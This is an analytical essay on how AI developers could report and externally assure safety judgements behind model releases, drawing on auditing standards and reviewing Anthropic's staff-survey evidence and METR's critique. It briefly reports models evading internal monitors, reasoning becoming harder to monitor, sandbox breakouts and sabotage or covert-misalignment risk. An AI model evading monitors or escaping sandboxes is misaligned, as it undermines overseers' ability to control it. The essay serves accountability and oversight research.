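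Each probability assumes that the events before it have happened, so the last one is the chance that safeguards fail against a serious group that the model could help. Multiplying the best estimates gives 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000, which is half the acceptable level. The developer then varies one probability at a time over its plausible range while keeping the other two at their best estimates.

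| Judged probability | Best estimate | Plausible range | Resulting risk per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious group attempts an attack using the model | 10% | 5% to 15% | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| The model can give the group decisive help | 10% | 5% to 40% | 2.5 to 20 |
| Safeguards fail to block that help | 5% | 3% to 8% | 3 to 8 |

The report should include the judgement about the model's ability because it is the only one that moves the result across the threshold, which happens when the probability exceeds 20%. The experts' estimates range widely because they disagree about whether the tests drew out everything the model can do, so the entry should be about elicitation.

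Varying one figure at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. If attempts and safeguard failures are both at the top of their ranges, the risk is 12 in 10,000 even with the best estimate of the model's ability. The developer should report those two judgements together, since the release depends on at least one of them being right.

The result also depends on the acceptable level and the ranges, which a developer could choose to suit itself. With an acceptable level of 6 in 10,000, each of the three judgements could cross the line alone, and with 25 in 10,000, none could. Narrowing the range for the model's ability to 5–18% would remove the only entry. Readers therefore need to know both the level and the ranges to trust the selection, and an outside reviewer should ask how the developer chose them.

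*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes more elaborate models of this kind, which break an attack into linked steps and estimate how much AI changes each one. Nine cybersecurity experts contributed estimates through a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing those of others. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew values for all the uncertain quantities together to produce a distribution of possible risks. This would catch the combination that the simpler calculation missed. But it cannot make the experts' estimates more accurate, and only one expert reviewed each baseline model.

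Nobody outside Anthropic can run such a calculation on its formula for misalignment risk, because the company grades the three quantities only in words.

### Who should choose

The developer knows most about which judgements were close, but it also has the strongest reason to choose flattering ones. OpenAI listed seven "most important things to know" about the safety of Astra's launch. Four describe ways the model is safer or more robust than its predecessor, and another announces wider monitoring. The first discloses the Critical threshold together with the stronger protections. Only the fifth, that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, is plainly unfavourable. OpenAI deserves credit for including it, and the list was not meant as a list of hard judgements, but a developer asked for its closest calls might well produce a similarly favourable list.

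An internal audit function would have less at stake in any one release. In Gomez and colleagues' design, its head proposes a plan of reviews to the board and can use company staff, outside specialists or both. The reviews could cover the model, the systems around it, or governance, including the controls on releases and the power to override them. They rate governance reviews as the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date, while model reviews need scarce specialists and must be repeated often. An internal auditor would therefore be better placed to check that nobody had kept an issue from the people approving a release than to settle a dispute about virology.

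But the board may want the release to go ahead, and Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit not independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. There is also little practice to build on, since Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at AI developers now covers governance.

Outside reviewers can raise matters that the company would prefer to leave out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Readers would learn little about this risk from model cards written for public releases. Reviewers may also have their own evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 using its own earlier measurements of the model and confidential material from the company.

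Reviewers depend on companies for access and sometimes for income. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the findings may fear losing future work or access after an unfavourable report. A reviewer may also choose only from judgements covered in the available documents and miss a closer call that the company never mentioned.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) judged the risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic published it with an internal review and one by METR. Selecting which judgements to report could also involve several parties. The developer would draft the list, internal audit would check that the starting pool was complete, and an outside reviewer could add items that the developer could not remove. Each party could still be biased, but the developer could drop an awkward judgement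 only if the other two each missed it or agreed to leave it out.

### Objections

A report could have too many entries, because a release involves hundreds of small judgements and a cautious developer might report dozens to protect itself. The test of whether the decision would have changed should remove most of them, as it would probably remove the treatment of refusals in Astra's laboratory test. The developer could keep a record of the excluded judgements for reviewers, with the reason for each exclusion. Unlike the auditors' equivalent, this record should also cover matters that the selectors dismissed early.

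Whoever selects the judgements might choose uncontroversial ones. The PCAOB's investor advisers already complain that critical audit matters are too routine, and an AI developer could likewise say in every report that biology is difficult to test. A sensitivity calculation makes this harder, because the developer has to include any judgement that could move the estimated risk across the threshold. It will not stop a developer willing to manipulate the ranges used in the calculation, which is the main reason to let an outsider add judgements to the report.

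A more serious objection is that if a company reveals that its release depended on one doubtful filter, attackers will know where to concentrate. In most cases, though, they would gain much more from learning how to defeat the filter than from learning that the company was unsure of it, and the entry can leave out the method. Developers already publish weaknesses at this level of detail. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it wanted to be transparent about the remaining risks, and at launch it disclosed that the model could sometimes evade its internal monitors. In the rare case where identifying the judgement would itself help an attacker, the developer should withhold the entry and say so.

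Rivals might also learn from the entries which abilities a company is worried about. But the test scores in system cards already reveal much of this, and a company's reasons for trusting its safeguards are less valuable to a competitor than its training methods. Companies should not leave out a judgement because it is commercially embarrassing, since the closest calls will often be the most embarrassing.

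## What the report of one judgement should contain

An auditor's entry on a key audit matter can be brief, because the auditor has also given an opinion on the accounts as a whole and management has explained the disputed figure in its notes. Readers of an AI release usually have neither an overall opinion nor an explanation from the developer, so an entry on a safety judgement has to give an informed outsider enough information to dispute the judgement. The eight fields below combine parts of auditing standards with parts of existing templates for AI and medicines, but are not themselves an existing standard.

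### The eight fields

An entry should begin with the question people decided, including the model and period it covered. Otherwise readers have to guess which question the answer belongs to, and questions that sound alike can need different evidence. For instance, whether a model can replace a junior researcher is a narrower question than whether it could speed up research enough to cause a catastrophe.

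The report should then state the conclusion and the decision that relied on it. A finding that justifies a trial with vetted testers may be too weak to justify a general release.

The entry should then list the evidence for and against the conclusion separately and identify the item that most influenced the conclusion. Staff defending a conclusion tend to mention contrary results only as caveats to individual tests, where readers can easily miss them. The entry should also state what the evidence would leave open even if all of it were correct, such as an untested use or an unchecked assumption.

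The field for rejected alternatives lists other conclusions the evidence allowed and other actions the company could have taken, with the reasons against them. A company that considered and rejected a month of further testing has made a different decision from one that never thought of it, even if both released the model on the same day.

Readers also need to know who decided and who dissented. Job titles are enough to identify the people who decided. The entry should say how many people dissented and why, but not name them, since staff who expect publicity may keep quiet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that developers disclose how long staff had to consider test results before deployment, because some teams have had only hours or days.

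Another field states what would reverse the conclusion, ideally using criteria the company fixed before it saw the results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026, shows why the timing matters. In one trial, PhD-level biologists used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had originally registered an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but lowered the threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and expert advice. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, which is above both thresholds, but an average of 3 would have been a warning sign only under the original one.

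The last field covers what outsiders checked, what they had access to, and which parts of the judgement they did not examine.

### What existing templates have and lack

The template in *Audit Cards* deals mainly with the circumstances of an evaluation. It has six features: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. To see how much of this was already public, Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on frontier systems and scored each item from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the company had chosen and paid the evaluators. An audit card would fill those gaps, but it has no field for the decision that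 someone later makes based on the evaluation.

STREAM comes closer. It is a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, which McCaslin and colleagues developed after consulting 23 experts. Most of its 28 criteria concern the tests themselves, such as how many questions the model answered and who graded them, but five concern what the developer made of the results. The developer has to report:

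- its conclusions and the evidence behind them;
- what results would have changed those conclusions, and whether it registered this in advance;
- how it expects the model's performance to improve in the near future;
- how long staff had to interpret the results;
- any notable uncertainties or disagreements.

Under STREAM, a developer whose staff all agreed has to say so, which makes it harder to leave out a dispute. For full marks, a developer whose staff disagreed must also explain how it dealt with the disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which three of eight safety staff dissent, an outside panel backs the majority by two votes to one, and the executives keep the risk rating but bring forward the next evaluation. STREAM does not require a developer to identify who made the final decision or which alternatives they rejected. It grades only the quality of the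 reporting, so a report can meet every criterion and still reach a bad conclusion.

A safety case links each piece of evidence through a series of claims to a conclusion about safety. The usual notations have places for claims, arguments, evidence, context and assumptions, which makes a safety case the best of these formats for finding a missing step in the reasoning. But it is meant to support a conclusion, and only versions that also record challenges have a place for evidence against that conclusion. The usual notations also have no place for who accepted the argument or what else they could have done.

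Medicines regulators use much shorter formats. The benefit-risk table of the US Food and Drug Administration has rows for the patient's condition, the current treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. One column contains the evidence and uncertainties for each row, and the next contains the conclusions and reasons. A reader can therefore accept the evidence and dispute the conclusion, which is hard to do in a system card that mixes the two. The European Medicines Agency's more numerical effects table lists a drug's main good and bad effects, their size in the treated and control groups, and the strength of the evidence. Few safety judgements about AI have a control group, so developers could more easily copy the American columns than the European numbers. Both tables record the judgement of a regulator that has examined the company's data, whereas an AI developer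 would be judging its own model.

| Field | Audit card | STREAM | Safety case | US medicines table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question decided | Partly: the goal of the evaluation | Partly: the threat and the ability tested | Yes: the main claim | Yes: do the benefits outweigh the risks? |
| Conclusion | Partly: what the scores mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence on both sides | No | Partly: sources ranked by importance | Partly: mostly support | Yes: benefits and risks |
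| What remains open | Yes | Yes | Partly: assumptions | Yes |
| Alternatives rejected | No | No | No | Partly: other treatments |
| Who decided and dissented | No | Partly: dissent only | No | No |
| What would reverse it | Partly: when the evaluation goes out of date | Yes | Partly: in versions with challenges | No |
| What outsiders checked | Yes | Partly: outside evidence and attestations | No | The regulator is the outsider |

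None of the four has a proper field for rejected alternatives or for who made the decision. The medicines table can leave out the decision-maker because readers know that the agency decided and can find the signatures elsewhere in its review. An AI developer's readers often have no such record to consult.

### Anthropic's judgement on automated research

Anthropic made a judgement of this kind in its February 2026 risk report, when Opus 4.6 was its most capable model. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was "very low". The danger was that AI might advance a field such as cyberwarfare, robotics or AI itself so quickly that it upset the balance of power, or that a model with dangerous goals might exploit the new technology. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for all these fields because it understood AI research best, and argued that Opus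 4.6 was not close to automating it fully.

Tests could no longer support this argument. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal suite. On another suite, made up of small research projects, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability of an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. The test could therefore no longer rule out that ability, but the score didn't show that the model had it.

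Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The main question was whether Opus 4.6, given better tools and scaffolding (the software through which a model plans and acts), could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Some of the experience respondents reported was with earlier versions of the model.

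Staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median estimate of 100%. They also reported that it could not manage an ambiguous task for a week by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

According to the system card, some respondents thought that Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, and in one test an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the level of safeguards Anthropic chose for the release, but was alarmed that the decision depended on a staff survey and thought the decision-making process had broken down.

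### What METR found

METR started its official review on 6 March 2026, after Anthropic gave it a confidential supplement that included the survey questions. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that the survey could establish little.

The lowest answer staff could choose for the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have looked the same whether everyone put the chance at 40% or at 1%, but only 1% would support a rating of "very low". METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting staff enter any percentage.

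Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and METR thought that staff might feel pushed in a conversation to give a reassuring answer.

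One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as negative. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

Fifteen answers are also few. If 15 randomly chosen employees all give the same answer, the share of the whole staff who would answer differently could still be as high as

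1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%

at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic's sample was not random, and the answers were unanimous only after the follow-up, so the real uncertainty was larger. METR nevertheless rated the sample size as a minor issue, perhaps because a thousand answers to the same question would still not have distinguished a 40% chance from a 1% chance.

METR also doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their work accurately. In its 2025 trial with experienced software developers, participants believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR considered the survey's wording a smaller problem. The survey's title named the safety level at issue, and the heading above the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months, which may have nudged staff towards low answers.

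Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic had not shown that automated AI research would become dangerous before automated work on, say, biological weapons. It had also considered only full automation, but METR pointed out that progress could accelerate enormously if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

For each of five claims by Anthropic, METR separately graded the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement with the claim. It found significant issues with the reasoning for three claims but agreed with four, including the conclusion that the risk was very low. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that the model's inability to fully automate research was enough to consider the risk low.

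METR agreed with the overall conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report: its own evaluations of the model, and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field. In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic published the rating in February, before those months of public use, so METR's agreement supports the rating as of spring but does not show that Anthropic had enough evidence when it published the rating.

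The original version of the review lists the missing answer as a significant issue. The updated version leaves it out of the main findings, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text, and explains the change in a footnote and an appendix. METR recommends that readers use the original.

### The judgement as an entry

The illustration below shows how Anthropic could have reported the judgement in February 2026. Anthropic did not write or approve this version. It includes facts about the survey that became public only through METR, and the conditions for reversing the conclusion are invented.

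| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Question decided | Is there a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, will cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field? |
| Conclusion and its use | Yes. Anthropic relied on this and its other low ratings when it judged that continuing to develop and deploy its models passed a societal cost-benefit test. |
| Evidence for | Main evidence: a survey of 16 staff. After follow-up, 15 saw a chance below 50% that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to tools and scaffolding. Staff found it unable to manage ambiguous week-long tasks. Internal tracking suggested steady progress in AI, with low confidence. |
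| Evidence against | Five of the 16 first gave a less reassuring answer, and one of them never answered the question directly. The model scored 0.613 on a test that could rule out entry-level ability only below 0.6. An experimental scaffold more than doubled its performance on another test. |
| What remains open | The survey cannot distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. Nobody tested whether AI research gives early warning for other fields, or whether research could accelerate dangerously without full automation. |
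| Alternatives rejected | Treating the entry-level threshold as reached. Anthropic was already preparing the report on sabotage risk that this would require, but still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. |
| Who decided and dissented | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided on the threshold, after one internal team assessed the model and another criticised the assessment. Five staff initially disagreed in the survey. The company had no consensus on how likely the wider threat was. |
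| What would reverse it | A median estimate above 5% in a new survey that accepts any percentage, or clear signs that AI progress was accelerating. |
| What outsiders checked | Nothing in this section so far. METR's review has not started. |

The entry puts "very low" close to "below 50%", so a reader can see the largest weakness without access to the questionnaire. In the actual report, Anthropic disclosed the 50% figure in its description of the survey, next to the result that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

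A reader could also see the gap between the question and the evidence. The question covers catastrophe through research in any field, while the survey covered one kind of job at one company. To answer the question from the survey, Anthropic had to assume that a model unable to replace a junior AI researcher could not automate AI research, that AI research would give early warning for other fields, and that anything short of full automation was safe enough. METR objected to the last two assumptions. Filling in the field for what remains open would have pushed Anthropic to state its assumptions, though a team could still leave out one it had never noticed.

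The format would have exposed the missing answer only if it required exact counts. Someone who sincerely believed that the respondent meant "no" could have filled in every field and still written "none of 16". McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague prompts with concrete questions to prevent superficial compliance. Similarly, an entry that relies on a survey should state how many people chose each answer, before and after any follow-up, and how many gave no answer.

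Other faults would have stayed hidden. Readers could have spotted the questionnaire's leading title and heading only if Anthropic had attached it. They would have needed METR's earlier research to know that people misjudge AI's effect on their own productivity. No reporting format can supply evidence that a company did not collect. A completed entry might also make a weak survey look more respectable, which is a good reason to have an outsider read the underlying material.

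The field for alternatives was the hardest to fill from the published documents. Anthropic explained in the card that it was preparing the sabotage report to avoid relying on such a subjective assessment of capability. It did not explain in either document why it chose "very low" over a more cautious rating such as "low".

### Keeping an entry up to date

The change log in the Opus 4.6 system card is a good example of how to record factual corrections. For each changed score, it lists the date, the old and new figures, and usually the reason. On 17 February, for example, Anthropic lowered one result from 53.1% to 53.0% after better software found three more instances of cheating. An entry on a judgement needs the same kind of log, with the original text still visible. For each change, the log should also include whether the conclusion still holds and who decided this.

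In this case, an update in May would have corrected the survey count and added evidence from METR's evaluations and the months of public use. The rating would have stayed at "very low", but the main reason would have changed from the survey to evidence gathered after the release. Readers would not learn of that change from an update that recorded only "rating unchanged".

Each entry should also have an expiry date. The survey's forecast covered the next three months, so it expired at about the time METR published its review. Staufer and colleagues suggest that auditors state in advance what would make an evaluation obsolete, such as substantial further training or a new use for the model. A more capable model should get a new entry. METR said its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, so by spring its agreement no longer covered all of Anthropic's models.

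Companies also change the question. The Opus 4.6 system card set the threshold at the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. By July 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 used a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". The new question may well be better, since it covers METR's point about acceleration without full automation. But a reader comparing the two answers cannot tell whether a difference comes from the models or from the new threshold. When a company rewords a question, it should answer both the old and new versions once, in the same entry.

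## Wording a judgement that cannot be verified

Suppose a developer concludes that the catastrophic risk from its new model is low, and an outside body reviews the evidence for three weeks. The reviewer may agree with the conclusion but cannot show that it is true, and readers who see the reviewer's name may think the reviewer has done so. Accountants have rules for this situation because a client may want a respected name beside a statement that no audit could verify.

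### Why nobody can give assurance that the risk is low

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general standard for assurance on anything other than past financial accounts, such as a greenhouse gas statement or a company's compliance with a law. Before accepting the work, practitioners must establish that certain preconditions hold. The two that matter most for AI are that suitable criteria exist, meaning benchmarks to measure the claim against, and that the practitioner expects to be able to get the evidence.

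Suitable criteria have five qualities: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. The sentence "catastrophic risk is low" is relevant to readers but does badly on the other four. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners get reasonably consistent results when applying them in similar circumstances, but Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagreed about which rating the same August report supports. Criteria are complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably affect readers' decisions, but Anthropic left the contractor platforms out of its February rating. Neutrality is doubtful when the company that chooses the word also benefits from it. The IAASB adds that "vague descriptions of expectations" are not suitable criteria.

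A developer could repair much of this with a definition. It might define "low" as a chance below 1 in 10,000 per year that the model causes an event killing more than 1,000 people. Two practitioners would then at least be testing the same claim, but they would still need evidence for it. If comparable models had run for *n* years in total without a catastrophe, the highest annual probability compatible with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, would be

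1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To get this below 1 in 10,000, the practitioner would need about 30,000 years of catastrophe-free operation by models similar enough to count.

The evidence therefore has to be indirect, such as tests, monitoring records and arguments about what a model can do. Indirect evidence does not by itself rule out assurance, since the IAASB accepts that evidence is ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive" and that it will be less objective when the claim is about the future. But it is hard to see how a practitioner could tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000 using the kinds of evidence that developers now publish. Asking the developer's staff is not enough either, because under the IAASB's rules a company's written statements to the practitioner are necessary but never sufficient evidence on their own.

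A subject or set of criteria that is unsuitable for a full-strength opinion is equally unsuitable for a weaker one, so a practitioner cannot solve the problem by offering less assurance. A practitioner who has started an assurance engagement also may not switch to a less demanding one because the evidence proved unobtainable.

The IAASB allows the practitioner to look for a narrower claim that passes both tests, such as "the company followed its written procedure for deciding whether the model had reached a threshold". But a narrower claim can leave out bad results. In the IAASB's example, a company wants assurance on its environmentally successful programmes, and the practitioner has to consider whether the company is leaving out more important programmes with worse results.

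### Limited assurance

In a full engagement, which accountants call reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives a positive opinion, for example that a company has complied with a law "in all material respects". Limited assurance involves less work, which may be mostly questioning staff and analysing figures. The practitioner then uses a double negative, saying that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company has not complied.

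How much readers can rely on a limited assurance conclusion depends on how thoroughly the practitioner looked for errors. The IAASB therefore requires the report to summarise the work done, usually in more detail than a reasonable assurance report would, and to state that the assurance is "substantially lower". A practitioner who finds reason to suspect a material error must keep investigating until they can confirm or dismiss the suspicion. If they can do neither, they must modify the conclusion or withdraw.

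An outside firm reviewing an AI release could write that nothing had come to its attention to suggest that the developer had skipped a test required by its safety framework. It could not properly give the same kind of assurance that the risk was low. Even the proper statement could mislead the public if a press office shortened it to "outside auditors found no problems".

The form is also a poor fit for some AI claims, even when the criteria are clear. For example, a developer may claim that its biological filters are running everywhere they should. While Anthropic's were off on its contractor platforms, a firm that checked such a claim mostly by interviewing staff might well have missed the problem, because the staff responsible did not know about it. The IAASB observes that a wrong conclusion can have such serious consequences for readers that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful.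 Claims about protection against mass-casualty weapons are a clear example.

### Agreed-upon procedures

An outsider can sometimes help most by carrying out specified checks and reporting the results without an opinion. The IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised), Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* (2020) covers this service. The client and the practitioner agree on the checks in advance, the practitioner performs them, and readers draw their own conclusions. The practitioner must state in the report that the work is "not an assurance engagement".

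The IAASB defines findings as factual results, and different practitioners who perform the same procedures should arrive at equivalent ones. This limits the verbs a practitioner can use. "Compare", "inspect", "recalculate" and "observe" may be acceptable, but "certify" and "verify" suggest an opinion. Even "review" is risky, because in accounting it is associated with limited assurance. The IAASB's example of a bad procedure is reviewing cost allocations to determine whether they are reasonable, because readers could disagree about what "reasonable" means.

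Many facts in a system card could be checked this way. A practitioner could recalculate the 3.1% sandbox figure for Mythos 5.2 from the logs, compare the version tested with the version released, or inspect the record of who approved the release and when. Counting the answers in Anthropic's staff survey would have exposed the missing answer, but it would not have exposed the coarse answer options, because nobody asks the practitioner to judge the survey's quality.

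For this reason the report must state that the practitioner "makes no representation" about whether the procedures were appropriate, and that further procedures might have revealed other matters. The practitioner must refuse the work if aware of facts that make the procedures inappropriate for their purpose, such as signs that the client chose them to bias readers. But the international ethics code for accountants does not require independence for this service, so the report must state whether the practitioner was required to be independent. An AI developer that published such a report should repeat that statement.

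Few AI evaluators could do either kind of work alone. Checking a biology test, for example, requires virologists as well as people trained in gathering evidence. IAASB (2026) has amended the parts of both standards that deal with outside experts, effective from 15 December 2026.

### Forecasts and their assumptions

A safety judgement is partly a forecast, and accountants have long reported on company forecasts without guaranteeing that they will prove accurate. The IAASB's standard for this work, ISAE 3400, applies only to financial forecasts. It is still the closest precedent for a safety argument that concludes with a number, because it requires the practitioner to address the assumptions, the calculation and the outcome separately.

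The practitioner normally gives only a negative statement about the assumptions, that nothing suggests they "do not provide a reasonable basis" for the forecast. The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, likewise permits limited assurance on the assumptions. The practitioner gives a positive opinion that management has properly prepared the forecast from those assumptions, but gives no opinion on the outcome and warns in the report that "actual results are likely to be different".

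This division would fit the earlier worked example of a biological attack, in which a developer multiplied three invented probabilities to get a risk of 5 in 10,000. An outside reviewer could confirm the multiplication and say whether anything suggested that the three estimates lacked a reasonable basis, but would not say that the risk is 5 in 10,000.

The auditor of a forecast concentrates on the assumptions that most affect the result, and checks that management has not chosen the ends of a range in a biased way. If the company does not adequately disclose what happens when one of these assumptions changes, the auditor must qualify the opinion, give an adverse one or withdraw. In the example, a plausible error about the model's ability would raise the risk from 5 to 20 in 10,000. A reviewer following the same rule could not give a clean report on a document that disclosed only the lower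 figure.

ISAE 3400 also distinguishes a forecast from a projection, which depends at least partly on hypothetical assumptions that management does not necessarily expect to come true. The auditor of a projection concludes that it is reasonable "assuming that" the hypothetical holds. Developers could use this wording far more often. Much of Anthropic's August argument holds only if its models lack strong covert capabilities, and a sentence beginning "assuming that our models cannot hide such abilities from us" would have put that condition beside the rating.

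The comparison fails in one respect. An auditor can check the accuracy of management's past forecasts, and next year's profit will show how accurate the current one was. If a developer puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 5 in 10,000 and no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the right figure was 5 or 50 in 10,000. Developers can build a track record only on shorter-term, more ordinary predictions, such as whether a model will be able to replace a junior researcher within three months.

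### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed conclusions

The IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* gives three alternatives to an auditor who cannot give a clean opinion on a company's accounts. The choice depends on what the problem is and whether it is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it is not confined to particular items, affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to readers' understanding.

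| What went wrong | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The statements are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

The IAASB uses the same scheme in ISAE 3000, where the practitioner gives a "conclusion" on other kinds of claim. The words "except for" mark a qualified conclusion. In an adverse conclusion, the practitioner says that the company's statement "does not present fairly" the facts. A practitioner who could not obtain enough evidence issues a disclaimer with the words "we do not express a conclusion".

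For AI, a qualified conclusion would be appropriate if a reviewer tested a developer's account of its safeguards and found it accurate, but could not test the monitoring of agents. An adverse conclusion would be appropriate if a developer claimed that its filters covered all use of its models, and the reviewer found platforms where 50,000 people were using the models without filters.

The choice between a qualification and a disclaimer depends on how the argument's claims support one another. Suppose a reviewer of Anthropic's August report was satisfied with seven of its eight claims but could find no good evidence on Claim 1, about covert capabilities. Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, so the missing evidence would be pervasive, and the reviewer would have to disclaim a conclusion on the whole argument instead of giving one with an "except for" qualification.

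If a client's restrictions would force a practitioner to disclaim a conclusion, the practitioner must normally turn the assurance work down at the outset. A developer therefore could not hire an accounting firm, deny it the logs and publish the resulting disclaimer under the firm's name. Where evidence is impracticable for anyone to obtain, practitioners may have to modify more of their conclusions, but they have the same duty to gather it. The XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter, records this principle in a note on ISSA 5000, the new international standard for assurance on sustainability reports.

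### A label for each claim

Few outside bodies that examine AI models work under these standards, and a system card contains hundreds of claims that nobody will audit. A simpler approach is to label each important claim with the kind of outside checking behind it. The four labels below are adapted from the accountants' distinctions and are not an existing scheme.

- **Checked directly:** an outsider repeated the measurement, or recalculated it from the original records, and reports the result.
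- **Process confirmed:** an outsider established that a step took place as described, but did not judge whether it produced the right answer.
- **Reasoning reviewed:** an outsider read the argument and reports whether the conclusion follows from the evidence presented, without having checked all of that evidence.
- **Asserted by the developer:** no outsider has checked the claim.

The invented sentences below show the difference that each label makes.

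| Label | Misleading | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Checked directly | Independent experts verified that the model stays in its sandbox. | An outside laboratory reran all 1,800 scenarios on the released version, and the model broke out in 3%. The laboratory did not test the model in real use. |
| Process confirmed | Our release process passed an external audit. | An outside firm inspected the approval record. The safety officer signed it two days after receiving the test results. The firm did not assess whether the approval was right. |
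| Reasoning reviewed | Leading virologists reviewed our finding that the risk is low. | Two outside virologists read our full argument. Both agreed with it on the condition that our tests drew out everything the model can do, which neither of them checked. |
| Asserted by the developer | The risk of catastrophic misuse is low. | We judge that the annual risk of catastrophic misuse is below 1 in 1,000. Nobody outside the company has examined this judgement. |

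Labels apply to individual claims rather than whole documents, because the same system card will contain all four kinds. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, by comparison, grade an audit as a whole. Labelling each claim also shows that a judgement can be more thoroughly scrutinised than a number, contrary to a common intuition. A precise score is "asserted by the developer" until somebody else reruns the test or checks the logs, while a judgement may have had weeks of outside criticism.

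The label "reasoning reviewed" needs the most care, since the reviewer may have rejected the reasoning. It should always appear with the reviewer's verdict, and accountants would have reason to object to the word "reviewed" without one. A conclusion also should not take the label of its best evidence. Even if an outsider has checked a test score directly, the inference from that score to "low risk" can be labelled "reasoning reviewed" at most.

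Developers could abuse the scheme by splitting easy facts into dozens of claims and getting a "checked directly" label for each. The best defence is to print the main conclusion's label first and in the same size as the others. Under an IAASB rule for a similar problem, a practitioner may not report with a symbol alone and must make the full written report readily available wherever the symbol appears. A label in a system card should likewise link to the outsider's own account of the work.

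### Words for likelihood

Labels show who checked a judgement, but the judgement still contains words like "unlikely", which Anthropic's risk report uses throughout without attaching numbers to them. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have tried to give such words fixed meanings.

*ICD 203*, a directive on analytic standards from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires American intelligence analysts to choose from fixed sets of terms. The *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) gives the probability range for each term. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses its own scale when the evidence is good enough to estimate a probability. The two scales share several words but define them differently.

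| Term | American intelligence | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

The differences between the scales are large enough to change a safety argument. In August, Anthropic judged that unknown severe pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely", and that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. "Somewhat likely" is on neither scale, so we treat it here as "likely". On the intelligence scale, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail against it is between 1% (0.05 × 0.20) and 9% (0.20 × 0.45). On the climate scale, it is between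 zero and 3.4% (0.10 × 0.34). The chance of a catastrophe is lower, because a misaligned model might never attempt one. But few people would call a 9% chance of having a misaligned model and inadequate safeguards "low", so Anthropic presumably had smaller numbers in mind, and readers have no way to find out which.

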